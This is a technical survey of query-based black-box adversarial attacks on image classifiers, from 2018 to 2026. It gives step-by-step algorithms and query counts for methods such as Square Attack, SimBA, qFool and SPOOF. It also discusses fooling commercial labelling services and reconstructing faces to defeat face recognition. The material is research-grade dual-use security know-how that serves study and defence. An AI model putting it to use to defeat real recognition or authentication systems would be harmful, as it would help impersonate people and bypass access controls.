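Du and colleagues picked the label "purple heron" when it had the lowest score of the five available. Its final score was about ten times that of the second label, but only 24.3%. A program that accepted Baidu's top label would have been fooled after 3,900 queries, while one that required a score of 50% would have rejected even the final image.

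Baidu's "non-animal" label is the kind of "nothing here" class that ImageNet lacks. It delayed this attack by 1,500 queries but did not stop it. Similarly, in the experiments on handwritten digits, adding a class for fooling images did not prevent new ones. However, Baidu presumably had not trained its "non-animal" class on images from attacks like this one.

The two tests show that an attacker can sometimes make a commercial service report a wrong label without having a photograph to start from. They do not show how often this works, because Du and colleagues present one successful attack per service and don't report the number of attempts. Both times they chose a target that was already on the service's list, so they have no result for a target fixed in advance that the service did not list. An attacker who needs to be recognized as one specific person would be in that situation. The tests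 also date from 2018, and the services' owners may have replaced the models since.

### Attempts to repeat the results

No independent group appears to have published a rerun of Region Attack on the same 1,000 targets. The 2019 rerun of NES supports the figures Ilyas and colleagues reported for attacks that start from a photograph, but it includes no attacks that start from a gray image. Suya and colleagues left Region Attack out of their comparison of attacks on classifiers that return only the top label and its score.

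In the closest later experiment, Gupta and colleagues started from a black canvas and attacked three other networks. They compared their method with the evolutionary searches of 2014, so they didn't test whether the average of 1,701 queries can be reproduced or whether repeating a patch helps.

All the Region Attack counts on ImageNet come from one group's runs against one undefended network. The headline figure also comes from the best of several settings that Du and colleagues tried on the same 1,000 targets. With that many targets, picking the best setting probably makes the attack look only slightly better than it is. A different network could change the result more, because the best patch size may depend on how the network processes an image.

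The fastest setting used about 1.7 million queries across all 1,000 targets, so rerunning it would take less than ten hours at 20 milliseconds per image.

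## 2018 to 2026: Smaller search spaces and momentum in later attacks

Most query attacks since 2018 alter a photograph within a tight bound. Like Region Attack, they search over far fewer numbers than the image has pixel values, and some also reuse earlier measurements. They mostly build on the bandit attack, which Ilyas and colleagues published in *Prior Convictions* two months before Region Attack.

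### Two kinds of tiling

In these later papers, "tiling" means dividing the image into blocks and changing all the pixels in a block by the same amount, whereas in Region Attack it means copying one patch across the image. On a 4 by 4 image, either method leaves four numbers to search, a to d. The last column below shows the slopes from the earlier patch example, in hundredths, at their positions in the image.

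| Repeated patch | Blocks | Slopes |
|---|---|---|
| a b a b | a a b b | 3, −1, 1, −2 |
| c d c d | a a b b | 0, 2, 1, 1 |
| a b a b | c c d d | 2, −1, −2, 0 |
| c d c d | c c d d | 1, −3, 2, 1 |

A signed step of 0.01 on the repeated patch raises the score by 0.0013, as before. For the blocks, the slopes of a to d add up to 4, 1, −1 and 1, so the same step raises the score by only 0.0007. If the slopes were instead 2 in the left half and −2 in the right half, they would cancel out for the patch, but the step on the blocks would raise the score by 0.0032.

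Whether blocks or a repeated patch work better depends on which pixels have similar slopes. Blocks suit photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object or background, while a repeated patch may suit a uniform gray image.

Block tiling is a special case of an older method, which estimates slopes for groups of pixels. *Local Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) credits Bhagoji and colleagues with dividing the pixels into small groups and measuring one slope per group, so that all the pixels in a group share queries.

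### The bandit attack

NES estimates the gradient from scratch at every step. Ilyas and colleagues point out that an attacker already knows that the gradient changes little from one step to the next and tends to have similar values at neighbouring pixels. They call these two facts priors.

On ImageNet photographs, the true gradients at successive steps of an NES attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 would mean identical directions. Averaging each gradient over square blocks, even large ones, gave a result that still pointed in a fairly similar direction to the original gradient.

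The attack keeps a running guess at the gradient, v, with one number per block and colour. It takes its name from bandit problems, in which a player learns the payoff only of the action taken. If s is the target's score, each round of a targeted version works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction u of the same size as v.
2. Enlarge v and u to the size of the image and send two images, x + ε(v + δu) and x + ε(v − δu), where ε and δ are small constants.
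3. Move v towards u if the first image scored higher and away from u if it scored lower, in proportion to the difference.
4. Move every pixel value of x by a fixed amount according to the sign of v, and clip the result to the bound.

If the score is close to linear, v changes both scores equally and cancels from the difference, leaving the slope along u, as in an NES estimate with a single direction. So v is in effect a running total of all the estimates so far. The version for an L∞ bound maps these totals into the range from −1 to 1 without changing their signs.

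This momentum does not decay, so the first estimate counts as much as the latest. For Region Attack, Du and colleagues recommended a momentum factor around 0.5, which makes older estimates lose weight much faster. The number of queries per step may partly explain the difference. A bandit step uses two queries, while an NES step uses about 50, so each bandit estimate is far noisier and averaging many of them helps more.

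Ilyas and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks. On Inception V3, with an L∞ bound and a limit of 10,000 queries, they got these results:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries, own successes | Average queries, images NES succeeded on |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 77.8% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandit, memory only | 88.4% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandit, memory and blocks | 95.4% | 1,117 | 703 |

The second column does not show the benefit of memory, because the bandit attack's average includes harder images on which NES failed. On the images that NES could also solve, memory cut the average number of queries by 30%, and blocks cut it by a further 42%. In Region Attack, too, the smaller search space saved more queries than momentum did.

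The bandit attack's halving of queries in untargeted attacks may not carry over to targeted ones. In a later test on Inception V3 with a bound of 0.05 and a limit of 100,000 queries, the bandit attack reached random target classes for 92.5% of photographs, with an average of 25,341 queries. The 2019 rerun of plain NES under the same conditions succeeded on 99.7%, with an average of 16,284. Different groups ran the two tests, and the bandit settings may have suited untargeted attacks better.

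### Evolution strategies on blocks

The targeted bandit figure comes from Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another But More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*. Their own attack combines block tiling with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns which combinations of changes tend to work. It keeps a probability distribution over possible changes to the photograph and repeats these steps:

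1. Draw a batch of candidate changes from the distribution and query the classifier with each.
2. Rank the candidates by how well they did.
3. Move the centre of the distribution towards the best ones.
4. Stretch the distribution along directions that have recently brought progress, and adjust its overall width.

Step 4 uses a running record of the overall direction of progress, which works similarly to momentum. The attack computes each candidate image as x + ε tanh(τ), where τ holds the numbers it searches over. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every candidate stays within the bound ε.

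The best targeted run used "50 tiles", which probably means 50 along each side, because 50 is not a square number. Each tile would then be about six pixels wide on an Inception V3 input, and with a separate value for each colour, the attack would search over 7,500 numbers instead of 268,203.

Meunier and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 photographs that Inception V3 labelled correctly, each with a random target class, a bound of 0.05 and a limit of 100,000 queries.

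| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 92.5% | 25,341 | 18,053 |
| Parsimonious | 100% | 7,184 | 5,116 |
| CMA-ES | 100% | 6,662 | 4,692 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 94.0% | 6,768 | 3,797 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, extreme values only | 64.2% | 8,957 | 4,619 |

The Parsimonious attack, from the paper that reran NES, changes each block by +ε or −ε, starting with large blocks and then dividing them into smaller ones. CMA-ES needed 7% fewer queries on average, a small advantage given how much slower it runs. Its full version tracks how every pair of numbers varies together, while the diagonal version treats each number separately and missed 6% of the targets.

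Allowing only the extreme values +ε and −ε lowered the success rate of diagonal CMA-ES from 94.0% to 64.2%. The Parsimonious attack has the same restriction and reached every target, so the restriction alone can't explain the failures. But the Parsimonious attack moves to progressively finer blocks, while the CMA-ES attack keeps the same grid throughout.

Meunier and colleagues also found that random block noise often fools a network with a single query. The best number of blocks was the same for three networks and several noise levels. This success of random noise explains part of their attack's low query counts, since an attack that starts with coarse random changes has a fair chance of succeeding almost at once. It applies only to untargeted attacks, because a random change will rarely produce the one class, out of 999 wrong ones, that a targeted attacker wants.

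### Random search with cosine waves and squares

Some later attacks try a change and keep it only if the score improves, without estimating a gradient. SimBA, from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, takes its changes from a fixed set of orthogonal directions. It picks an unused direction at random and adds a step along it. If that doesn't help, it tries subtracting the step, and if neither helps, it moves on to another direction. On average this takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries per direction.

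The simplest directions change one colour channel of one pixel. The alternative, SimBA-DCT, uses cosine waves that spread over the whole image, starting with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adding higher ones once those have all been used. The directions are all at right angles to each other, so the squared lengths of the steps add up. After T steps of length 0.2, the image is at most 0.2√T from the original in L2 distance, or 6.3 after 1,000 steps.

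On ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, both versions attacked 1,000 photographs with random target classes:

| Directions | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | 100% | 7,899 | 7,038 | 9.53 |
| Low frequencies | 96.5% | 8,824 | 4,854 | 7.04 |

Searching only low frequencies let the typical attack succeed with 31% fewer queries, but attacks on a few targets still failed after 60,000 queries. Region Attack's smallest patch had a similar drawback, because it worked much better for some classes than for others.

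*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) allows larger changes. It begins by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel of a stripe by +ε or −ε. Each later query tries new shifts of +ε or −ε inside a single square at a random position. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, from 67 pixels wide to 4 with a budget of 10,000 queries on Inception V3.

Each query in Square Attack tests a change that the attack can keep, whereas NES uses about 50 queries to measure the slopes before each step. Like the evolutionary search of 2014, Square Attack gets no information from a failed trial except that it failed. This is workable because each trial changes a whole square by the largest amount the bound allows, so a successful trial can raise the score a lot. Square Attack doesn't need momentum because it keeps a change only after measuring its effect.

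In untargeted attacks on Inception V3 with a bound of 0.05, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of photographs and averaged 197 queries, compared with 957 for the bandit attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that Square Attack's advantage over earlier attacks is greatest in untargeted attacks.

### Why coarse changes have a larger effect

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Each filter multiplies the pixel values under it by fixed weights and adds up the results. Suppose a 3 by 3 filter has equal weights of 1/9. If all nine pixels rise by ε, the filter's output also rises by ε. If each pixel instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel, and the output typically moves by only ε/3. Deeper layers combine outputs from larger areas, where random changes cancel even more.

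Andriushchenko and colleagues also argue for squares in particular. A filter's output can change by the largest possible amount only if every pixel under the filter changes. Among shapes with the same number of pixels, a square lets the filter fit entirely inside it in the most positions. With 36 pixels, a 3 by 3 filter fits inside a 6 by 6 square in 16 positions, a 3 by 12 rectangle in 10, and a 2 by 18 rectangle in none.

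They tested this on ResNet-50 by varying the shape of each change and whether its pixels changed together. These attacks were untargeted, with a bound of 0.05, and all succeeded.

| Change tried with each query | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels, each with its own sign | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels, one sign per colour | 339 | 53 |
| Square, each pixel with its own sign | 153 | 15 |
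| Rectangle, one sign per colour | 93 | 16 |
| Square, one sign per colour | 73 | 11 |

Putting the changed pixels next to one another made the largest difference. Squares did only slightly better than rectangles.

In SimBA's tests on ResNet-50, stepping one way or the other along a low-frequency direction lowered the score of the correct class for 98% of the directions tried, compared with 73% for single pixels. The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10, probably because its images are only 32 pixels wide and have little fine detail for an attacker to ignore. Targeted attacks there averaged 353 queries with low frequencies and 322 with single pixels.

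The filter argument concerns how much the network's internal values can change, not which class benefits, so it supports untargeted attacks more strongly than targeted ones. By the earlier formula for NES, blocks six pixels wide could raise the expected gain per step up to sixfold, but only if all the slopes within each block agree. The bandit attack's 42% saving from blocks is a factor of 1.7.

Low frequency also doesn't fully explain why some patterns work well. Square Attack starts with vertical stripes only one pixel wide, yet they more than halved the median number of queries compared with a uniformly random start. Because the stripes are vertical, a filter receives the same pattern all the way down the image. Region Attack's repeated patch may work for a similar reason, since it also repeats a fine pattern in many places.

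This advantage seems to depend on the type of network. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, by Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), tested Square Attack on Inception V3, a convolutional network that slides filters over an image, and on ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a set of patches. The median untargeted attack took 31 queries on Inception V3 and 102 on ViT-B/16. Krone and colleagues suspect that the striped start, designed for convolutional networks, works poorly on transformers.

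Their own attack, RIBA, searches over a 32 by 32 perturbation and enlarges it to the size of the image. For Inception V3, they found that it worked better to "repeat" the perturbation to 64 by 64 before enlarging it, but they give no figures for the comparison. If "repeat" means placing copies side by side, RIBA combines both kinds of tiling, and the result would be rare evidence that repeating a patch also helps on photographs.

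### 2026: Choosing a target early

An untargeted attack that only lowers the correct class's score can raise first one wrong class and then another without any of them overtaking the correct class. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) run the attack untargeted for a few steps, then pick the leading wrong class and raise its score from then on. They still count any wrong label as a success.

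With a bound of 8/255 and a limit of 10,000 iterations on ResNet-50, choosing a target raised the success rate from 43% to 70% for SimBA, and from 81% to 94% for a version of Square Attack that only lowers the correct class's score. It made no difference when Square Attack used its usual objective, the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival. That objective already favours whichever rival is ahead. An iteration of SimBA can take two queries, so its limit of 10,000 iterations allowed more than 10,000 queries.

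The bandit attack did not benefit either. Its success rate fell from 25% to 24% on ResNet-50 and from 49% to 41% on VGG-16, an older convolutional network. Tariolle and Yger conclude that estimating gradients already gives an attack enough direction. They may be right, but the bandit attack did badly throughout these tests, so poor settings could have hidden a benefit.

In one check, they chose the wrong class at random instead of taking the leading one, and success fell to 14% for SimBA and 53% for Square Attack. These rates include cases where the attack produced any wrong label, so the attacks reached the chosen class at most that often. An attacker who can accept whichever wrong class is leading has a far easier task than one who needs a particular class. Du and colleagues had the easier task in their tests on commercial services, where they picked targets already on the returned list.

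### 2026: Painting with strokes

STROKE covers a small part of a photograph with thin coloured rectangles and puts no limit on how much the covered pixels change. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, describe each rectangle by its position, angle, size and colour. The attack has two phases:

1. Add strokes one at a time. For each new stroke, try 25 random versions and keep the one that gives the target the highest score.
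2. When the strokes cover the chosen share of the image, on average over the batch of photographs, stop adding. Remove one stroke at a time, try 25 replacements, and keep a replacement only if it raises the target's score.

The targeted attacks used strokes 6 pixels long and 1 or 2 pixels wide. At 2% coverage of a 224 by 224 image, about 84 of the wider strokes fit without overlapping. Each stroke has two position coordinates, an angle and three colour values, so the attack searches over only about 500 numbers.

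Gupta and colleagues attacked 500 photographs with random target classes and a limit of 10,000 queries. Their averages count each failure as 10,000 queries.

| Network | Success, 1% coverage | Average queries | Success, 2% coverage | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.8% | 8,183 | 43.0% | 7,544 |
| VGG-16 | 71.8% | 5,255 | 80.0% | 4,417 |
| ViT-B/16 | 69.6% | 6,086 | 70.8% | 5,684 |

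Even a search over 500 numbers can fail more than half the time, either because strokes cannot draw an image that the network assigns to the target class or because 10,000 queries are too few. Strokes worked better on the transformer than on ResNet-50, unlike Square Attack's striped start, so an attack's success on one convolutional network is a poor guide to its success on other networks.

IMPACT, an earlier attack with irregular patches, reportedly reached 57.8% of the targets on ResNet-50 at 2% coverage, more than STROKE. Gupta and colleagues took that number from the IMPACT paper and reran IMPACT only for untargeted attacks, so it is unclear which attack is better at reaching a chosen class.

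### From a photograph or from gray

The targeted results differ in almost every condition that affects the number of queries:

| Attack | Starting image | Network | Limit on the change | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region Attack (2018) | Gray | Inception V3 | None | 100% | 1,701 |
| NES with bound (2018) | Gray | Inception V3 | 0.05 per value | 100% | 3,948 |
| NES with bound (2019 rerun) | Photograph | Inception V3 | 0.05 per value | 99.7% | 16,284 |
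| CMA-ES on blocks (2019) | Photograph | Inception V3 | 0.05 per value | 100% | 6,662 |
| SimBA, single pixels (2019) | Photograph | ResNet-50 | None per value | 100% | 7,899 |
| STROKE (2026) | Photograph | VGG-16 | About 2% of pixels | 80.0% | 4,417 |

STROKE has the lowest average query count among the attacks that start from a photograph, but it failed on a fifth of its targets. Dividing its average by its success rate gives about 5,500 queries per success on VGG-16 and about 17,500 on ResNet-50. STROKE was also limited to 10,000 queries per target, compared with 100,000 for CMA-ES.

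SimBA's result is hard to compare with results under the 0.05 bound because SimBA changes some pixel values by 0.2, four times that limit, and leaves many others unchanged. Inception V3 was also noticeably harder than ResNet-50 for SimBA's untargeted attacks, so the figure of 7,899 queries may be too low for Inception V3, the network that Region Attack attacked.

The closest comparison is between CMA-ES and Du and colleagues' Region Attack, which both reached every target on Inception V3. Region Attack needed about a quarter as many queries, but it did not have to keep its changes to the image within a bound or override an object already in the starting image.

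The three rows with a bound of 0.05 per value are more comparable. Replacing NES with CMA-ES on blocks cut the average for photographs by a factor of 2.4, but it was still higher than the average for plain NES from gray. The earlier cautions about comparing the two NES rows still apply, but the gap suggests the starting image mattered at least as much as the search method.

Running CMA-ES or Square Attack from the same gray image, with the same 1,000 targets and no bound, would test Region Attack's design more fairly. If a newer method needed only a few hundred queries in that test, the repeated patch would be mainly of historical interest. If it needed about 1,700, most of the progress since 2018 would be in handling photographs and tight bounds.

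## 2019 to 2026: Label-only answers and starting images built from patches or generators

The attacks in that comparison all use the classifier's scores. An attacker who sees only the top label can't tell which changes to a gray image bring it closer to the target class, so label-only attacks usually start from a photograph of that class.

### Why a gray start gives no direction

The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues estimates a gradient by counting how many slightly changed copies of an image get the target label. Small changes to a gray image don't change the classifier's answer. If the target is "stingray", the count is 0 out of 50, and it stays at 0 when the attacker adds or subtracts a noise pattern. Every difference in the NES formula is then zero, and so is the estimated gradient.

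Other label-only attacks estimate a direction from individual labels. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) introduced one called qFool. It adds small noise patterns η₁ to ηₙ, all of the same length, to separate copies of an image and gives each pattern a value zᵢ. In the targeted version, zᵢ is +1 if the noisy copy gets the target label and −1 if it doesn't. The estimated direction is the sum of zᵢηᵢ, scaled to length 1.

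Suppose an image has two pixel values, and that the classifier reports the target class whenever the first value exceeds some threshold. The attacker tries four noise patterns, first at an image exactly on the threshold and then at a gray image far below it:

| Noise pattern | Vote at the boundary | Vote at the gray image |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | +1 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 |
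| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| Sum of votes times patterns | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |

The sum points straight towards the target class at the boundary. The votes carry no information at the gray image, where random patterns would give a sum that is not exactly zero but points in a random direction.

Larger noise changes an image's label more often, and the untargeted version of qFool starts by adding such noise. Liu and colleagues consider it almost impossible to reach one specific class this way. The attacker could also move the image from class to class, but the labels along the way would not show whether it was getting closer to the target class.

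### Walking along the boundary from a target photograph

Targeted qFool starts with a source photograph x₀ and any photograph of the target class, and proceeds as follows:

1. Blend the two photographs and search for the point on the line between them where the label changes. Ten halvings locate it to within a thousandth of the distance.
2. Send small noisy variations of that boundary image and use the votes to estimate the direction that leads deeper into the target class.
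3. Take a short step in that direction.
4. Search the line from the new image back to x₀ for another boundary image, which should be closer to x₀. Return to step 2.

The older Boundary Attack does not use the estimate in step 2. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) describes the attack as trying random sideways steps at a constant distance from the source photograph until one leads deeper into the target class, then moving a little towards the source. The result can be very close to the source photograph, but reaching it typically takes hundreds of thousands of queries.

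Brunner and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack and their own version of it on Inception V3 with random target classes. They counted an attack as successful once the L2 distance to the source image fell below 25.89, which is the distance if every pixel value changes by 0.05. Within 15,000 queries, the Boundary Attack succeeded on 31% of 1,000 photographs, and their version, which used smoother noise and was guided by gradients from another network, succeeded on 63%. They report a median of 3,406 queries for their version, but it had succeeded on only half of the photographs by 10,000 queries, so that can't be the median over the whole set.

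*CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) changes the search for the next boundary image by following a semicircle whose diameter runs from the source to the current boundary image. If that diameter has length D, a point on the semicircle at angle ψ from it lies at distance D cos ψ from the source, which is half of D at 60 degrees. Any new boundary image on the arc is therefore closer to the source, even if the estimated direction is poor.

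This works well if the boundary is fairly flat. When Reza and colleagues plotted the boundary for five targeted attacks, they found that the target region was narrow and strongly curved. Their variant for this case, CGBA-H, first finds a point on the arc that still has the target label and then searches straight towards the source. The table gives the median L2 distance to the source on ResNet-50:

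| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGBA, untargeted | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| CGBA, targeted | 78.99 | 41.71 | 17.26 | 5.38 |
| CGBA-H, targeted | 56.01 | 21.83 | 9.47 | 4.03 |

For the smaller images this network takes, changing every value by 0.05 corresponds to a distance of 19.4. The typical targeted attack with CGBA-H gets that close after between 5,000 and 7,500 queries. It needs about 15,000 queries to get as close as the untargeted attack does in 1,000.

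None of these query counts measures how hard it is to find an image of the target class, which is all an input-free attacker needs. The attacks start with such an image and use all their queries to make it look like something else.

### Choosing a better starting photograph

The starting image still affects how much work remains. Reza and colleagues compared using one random photograph of the target class with trying 50 and keeping the one whose boundary image was closest to the source. With one photograph, the first boundary image was about 85 from the source and took around 20 queries to find. Trying 50 reduced that distance by more than 30 and took about 110 more queries.

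The distance between the starting photograph and the original seems to matter less. Liu and colleagues turned a picture of a school bus into "sunflower" three times, starting from a different sunflower photograph each time and using about 100,000 queries per run. The result was closest to the bus picture when the attack started from the most distant sunflower. The network may process photographs with similar pixel values quite differently. These are only a few cases, though, and 100,000 queries may be enough to make up for a bad starting image.

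### Copy and Paste

A photograph of the target class contains many pixels that have little to do with its label. Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (2019), in *Copy and Paste*, keep only the important part and paste it into the source photograph. Their method has five steps:

1. Take several photographs of the target class and use a second network, which the attacker owns, to mark the pixels that matter most for the label.
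2. Smooth and enlarge the marked areas so that they form solid patches, such as the face of a lion.
3. Scale the patches at random and blend them into the source photograph at random positions to make 50 candidates.
4. Send the candidates to the classifier in order of their distance from the source, and stop at the first that gets the target label. This usually happens within ten queries.
5. Continue with the improved Boundary Attack, which now has to change only the area around the patch.

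Diehl and colleagues tested this on Inception V3 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a random target class for each, and the same distance limit of 25.89. Their query totals include the queries used to find the starting image.

| Start and settings | Success by 1,000 queries | By 5,000 | By 15,000 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest photograph of the target class | 9% | 46% | 80% | 5,485 |
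| Pasted patch | 38% | 75% | 90% | 1,541 |
| Pasted patch, tuned settings | 49% | 86% | 96% | 1,028 |

The paper's 81% reduction compares the first row with the last. The pasted patch accounts for a 72% reduction, and the rest comes from new attack settings. Nobody ran the new settings with the old starting image, so they might have helped there too.

The distance limit also favours patches, because it does not cap the change to any one pixel. A limit of 25.89 allows changes of 0.25 to every value in a patch of about 60 by 60 pixels, if the rest of the picture stays the same. Some of the pasted images were within the limit before the attack itself began, including one with a snake that took a single query. Most of these patches would far exceed a limit of 0.05 per value. Diehl and colleagues themselves say that an image that visibly contains both a car and a dog should not count as adversarial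 if the classifier reports the dog.

Both starts in this experiment need photographs of the target class, and the pasted patch also needs a second network.

### What a target photograph is worth

*Copy and Paste* compares two ways of using target photographs. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also measures the effect of using a photograph of something other than the target. It reduces every direction to its signs, so each pixel value of the source photograph moves up or down by the same amount r. When the direction comes from a reference photograph, each value moves towards the corresponding value in that photograph.

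The test used 5,000 source photographs for each dataset and 200 values of r between 0 and 1 for each direction. A direction counted as a success if any of the resulting images got the target label. The last column below comes from a separate test of RayS, an older attack that uses no reference. RayS starts by brightening all the pixels equally, then flips the sign of the change in blocks of pixels.

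| Dataset | Classes | Unrelated reference | Target-class reference | RayS finds a start within 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21.5% | 38.7% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 3.6% | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.52% | 10.12% | 0% |

A target photograph helps far more when there are more classes. It less than doubles the success rate on CIFAR-10 but multiplies it by 19 on ImageNet. RayS found no starting point in any of 1,000 ImageNet attacks, so its true success rate there is probably below 0.3%.

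For an attacker who has no picture of the target class, 0.52% is discouraging but not hopeless. If every unrelated photograph had that chance of working, the attacker would need about 190 of them on average, and testing each at up to 200 strengths could take some 38,000 queries. Some targets are surely much harder than others, so the real average could be far higher. These attacks also started from photographs of ordinary objects, and Yuan and colleagues did not try a gray image. With a gray start, each colour value would become either 0.5 + r or 0.5 − r, which would reduce the reference photograph to at most eight colours. A network might well recognize a goldfish in such an image more easily than in a mixture of goldfish and dog.

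GuidedRay uses photographs of the target class as references. It rotates, crops or recolours a reference, or adds noise to it, and tests each resulting direction with one query. Once a direction reaches the target class, the search from RayS reduces the size of the change. GuidedRay works much better with a variety of references. Within 5,000 queries, and under a loose bound of 0.2 on the change to each value, it reached 40.2% of ImageNet targets with one reference and 77.4% with 30.

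Two figures in the paper are hard to reconcile. The one-query test reportedly accepted 47.2% of directions from ImageNet references, but only 10.12% reached the target when the researchers tried 200 strengths for each. A direction that passes the one-query test should nearly always pass the 200-strength test too. The two tests may have handled pixel values outside the valid range differently.

### A start that needs no reference

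An untargeted attacker can build a better starting image than random noise without any reference photograph. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, which builds its start from the source photograph alone and uses no queries to do so. DPAttack splits the photograph into small blocks and describes each as a sum of cosine waves. It then measures how much each wave varies from block to block, draws random noise with the same variation, and keeps only the signs of the result.

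On ResNet-50, reaching some wrong class took an average change of 0.078 per pixel value in this direction, compared with 0.363 for ordinary random noise and 0.518 for brightening the whole image. With the same search method and a limit of 500 queries, attacks on a transformer succeeded for 85.5% of photographs when they began from the new start and 70.5% when they began from random noise.

The method is of little use to an attacker who starts from a blank image. In a uniform gray image all the blocks are the same, so no wave varies from block to block and the noise has size zero. The published rule replaces zeros with +1, so the attacker brightens every pixel equally, as in RayS. The full attack also tries a start with coloured squares, which would still work on a gray image.

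It is also unclear whether this starting image would help an attack reach a chosen class. Liu and colleagues explain that their noise copies the strength of the waves but not their phase, which is how the waves line up to form edges and shapes. They suggest taking the phase from an image of the target class, but the attack would then need a target photograph again.

### Searching a generator instead of pixels

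An attacker can also get a realistic starting image from a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. StyleGAN, for example, uses codes of 512 numbers. It was trained on photographs of many people, so almost any random code produces a plausible face. The attacker can therefore start from a realistic face without having a photograph of the target.

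Randomly generated faces suit label-only access, because the attacker can send them and read the labels. In 2022, researchers sent 80,000 random queries to a face classifier and found images for most of its identities. All the identities shared those queries, as the classes did in the evolutionary search of 2014. If the classifier labels one generated face in 20,000 as a certain person, an attacker targeting that person needs 20,000 queries on average and has a 98% chance of success within 80,000. At one face in 200,000, that chance falls to 33%.

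Scores allow a more directed search. *CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) attacks CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption. It evolves a generator's latent codes to find a single picture that CLIP matches strongly to many different captions. The picture need not show what any of the captions describe, so it is a fooling image even though the generator was trained on real pictures. Using a generator narrows the search and makes the images more natural, but it does not guarantee that they contain the target.

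### Reconstructing a face from similarity

Reconstructing an unknown face from a recognition system's answers is the closest case to attacking the system without a face it accepts. The system turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares it with the enrolled person's embedding. If the attacker can see how similar the two embeddings are, they can tell from each query whether a change to the face has helped, even while the system still rejects it.

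Razzhigaev, Kireev and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Face Recovery from Identity Features*, build up a face by adding random soft-edged blobs and keeping those that bring the embedding closer to the target's. Using blobs requires very little prior knowledge, only that faces consist of smooth light and dark areas. But the attacker needs the target's embedding, for example from a stolen database. A second recognition network could also identify the right people from the reconstructed faces. This is better evidence of a real likeness than a high score from the network under attack, which a fooling image could also get.

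DarkerBB (2025) needs only the similarity score. It searches through combinations of eigenfaces, which are the main ways in which a collection of face photographs differs from the average face. Measuring how the score changes with each value in a colour image of 112 by 112 pixels would take 75,264 queries, at two per value. Doing the same for 500 eigenfaces would take 1,000. However, the attacker can produce only faces that those 500 eigenfaces can represent, and needs a collection of other people's photographs to compute them.

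Both methods need a similarity score to follow, and a phone lock that only accepts or rejects doesn't provide one. The attacker can only send generated faces until the lock accepts one. If the lock wrongly accepts one such face in 100,000, this will take 100,000 attempts on average, and most phones ask for a passcode after a few failed attempts.

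## 2025: Blank-canvas attacks on newer classifiers

SPOOF, which Gupta and colleagues published in December 2025, starts from a black image and changes one colour value at a time. Like the evolutionary searches of 2014, it looks for images that the classifier assigns to the target class with high confidence. An attacker who can read all the class scores can run it without a generator or a collection of faces.

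### One colour value per query

SPOOF is about as simple as a query attack can be:

1. Start with an all-black image.
2. Pick a random pixel and one of its three colour channels.
3. Replace that value with a random number between 0 and 1.
4. Send the new image. If the target's score has risen, keep the change. Otherwise undo it.
5. Return to step 2 until the query budget runs out.

With "maze" as the target and made-up scores, the first three queries might go like this:

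| Change tried | Score before | Score with the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red at pixel A, from 0 to 0.83 | 0.1000% | 0.1021% | Keep |
| Blue at pixel B, from 0 to 0.35 | 0.1021% | 0.1016% | Undo |
| Green at pixel A, from 0 to 0.60 | 0.1021% | 0.1038% | Keep |

The image is now black except for one amber pixel. As in Square Attack, a failed trial tells the attacker only that it failed.

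The gains in this example are realistically small. On ResNet-50, the typical finished image had about 630 changed pixels and a target score of 98%. If the target score started at 0.1% and every changed pixel multiplied the target's odds by the same factor, that factor was about 1.017. The first successful change would then raise the score from 0.1000% to 0.1017%, so SPOOF, like ZOO, needs precise scores.

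### Success and confidence on three networks

Gupta and colleagues ran SPOOF on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, with every ImageNet class as a target. They gave each target its own black canvas and 50,000 queries, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

| Network | Success rate | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 89.12% | 96.85% | 75.42% | 2.35% |
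| ResNet-50 | 96.04% | 98.02% | 79.53% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 100% | 99.61% | 99.41% | 3.62% |

The medians make the two convolutional networks look easier to fool than they were. On AlexNet, the better half of the targets must average between 96.85% and 100%, so the weaker half can average only about 51% to 54%. By the same calculation, the weaker half averages about 59% to 61% on ResNet-50. On ViT-B/16, even the weaker half averages about 99%.

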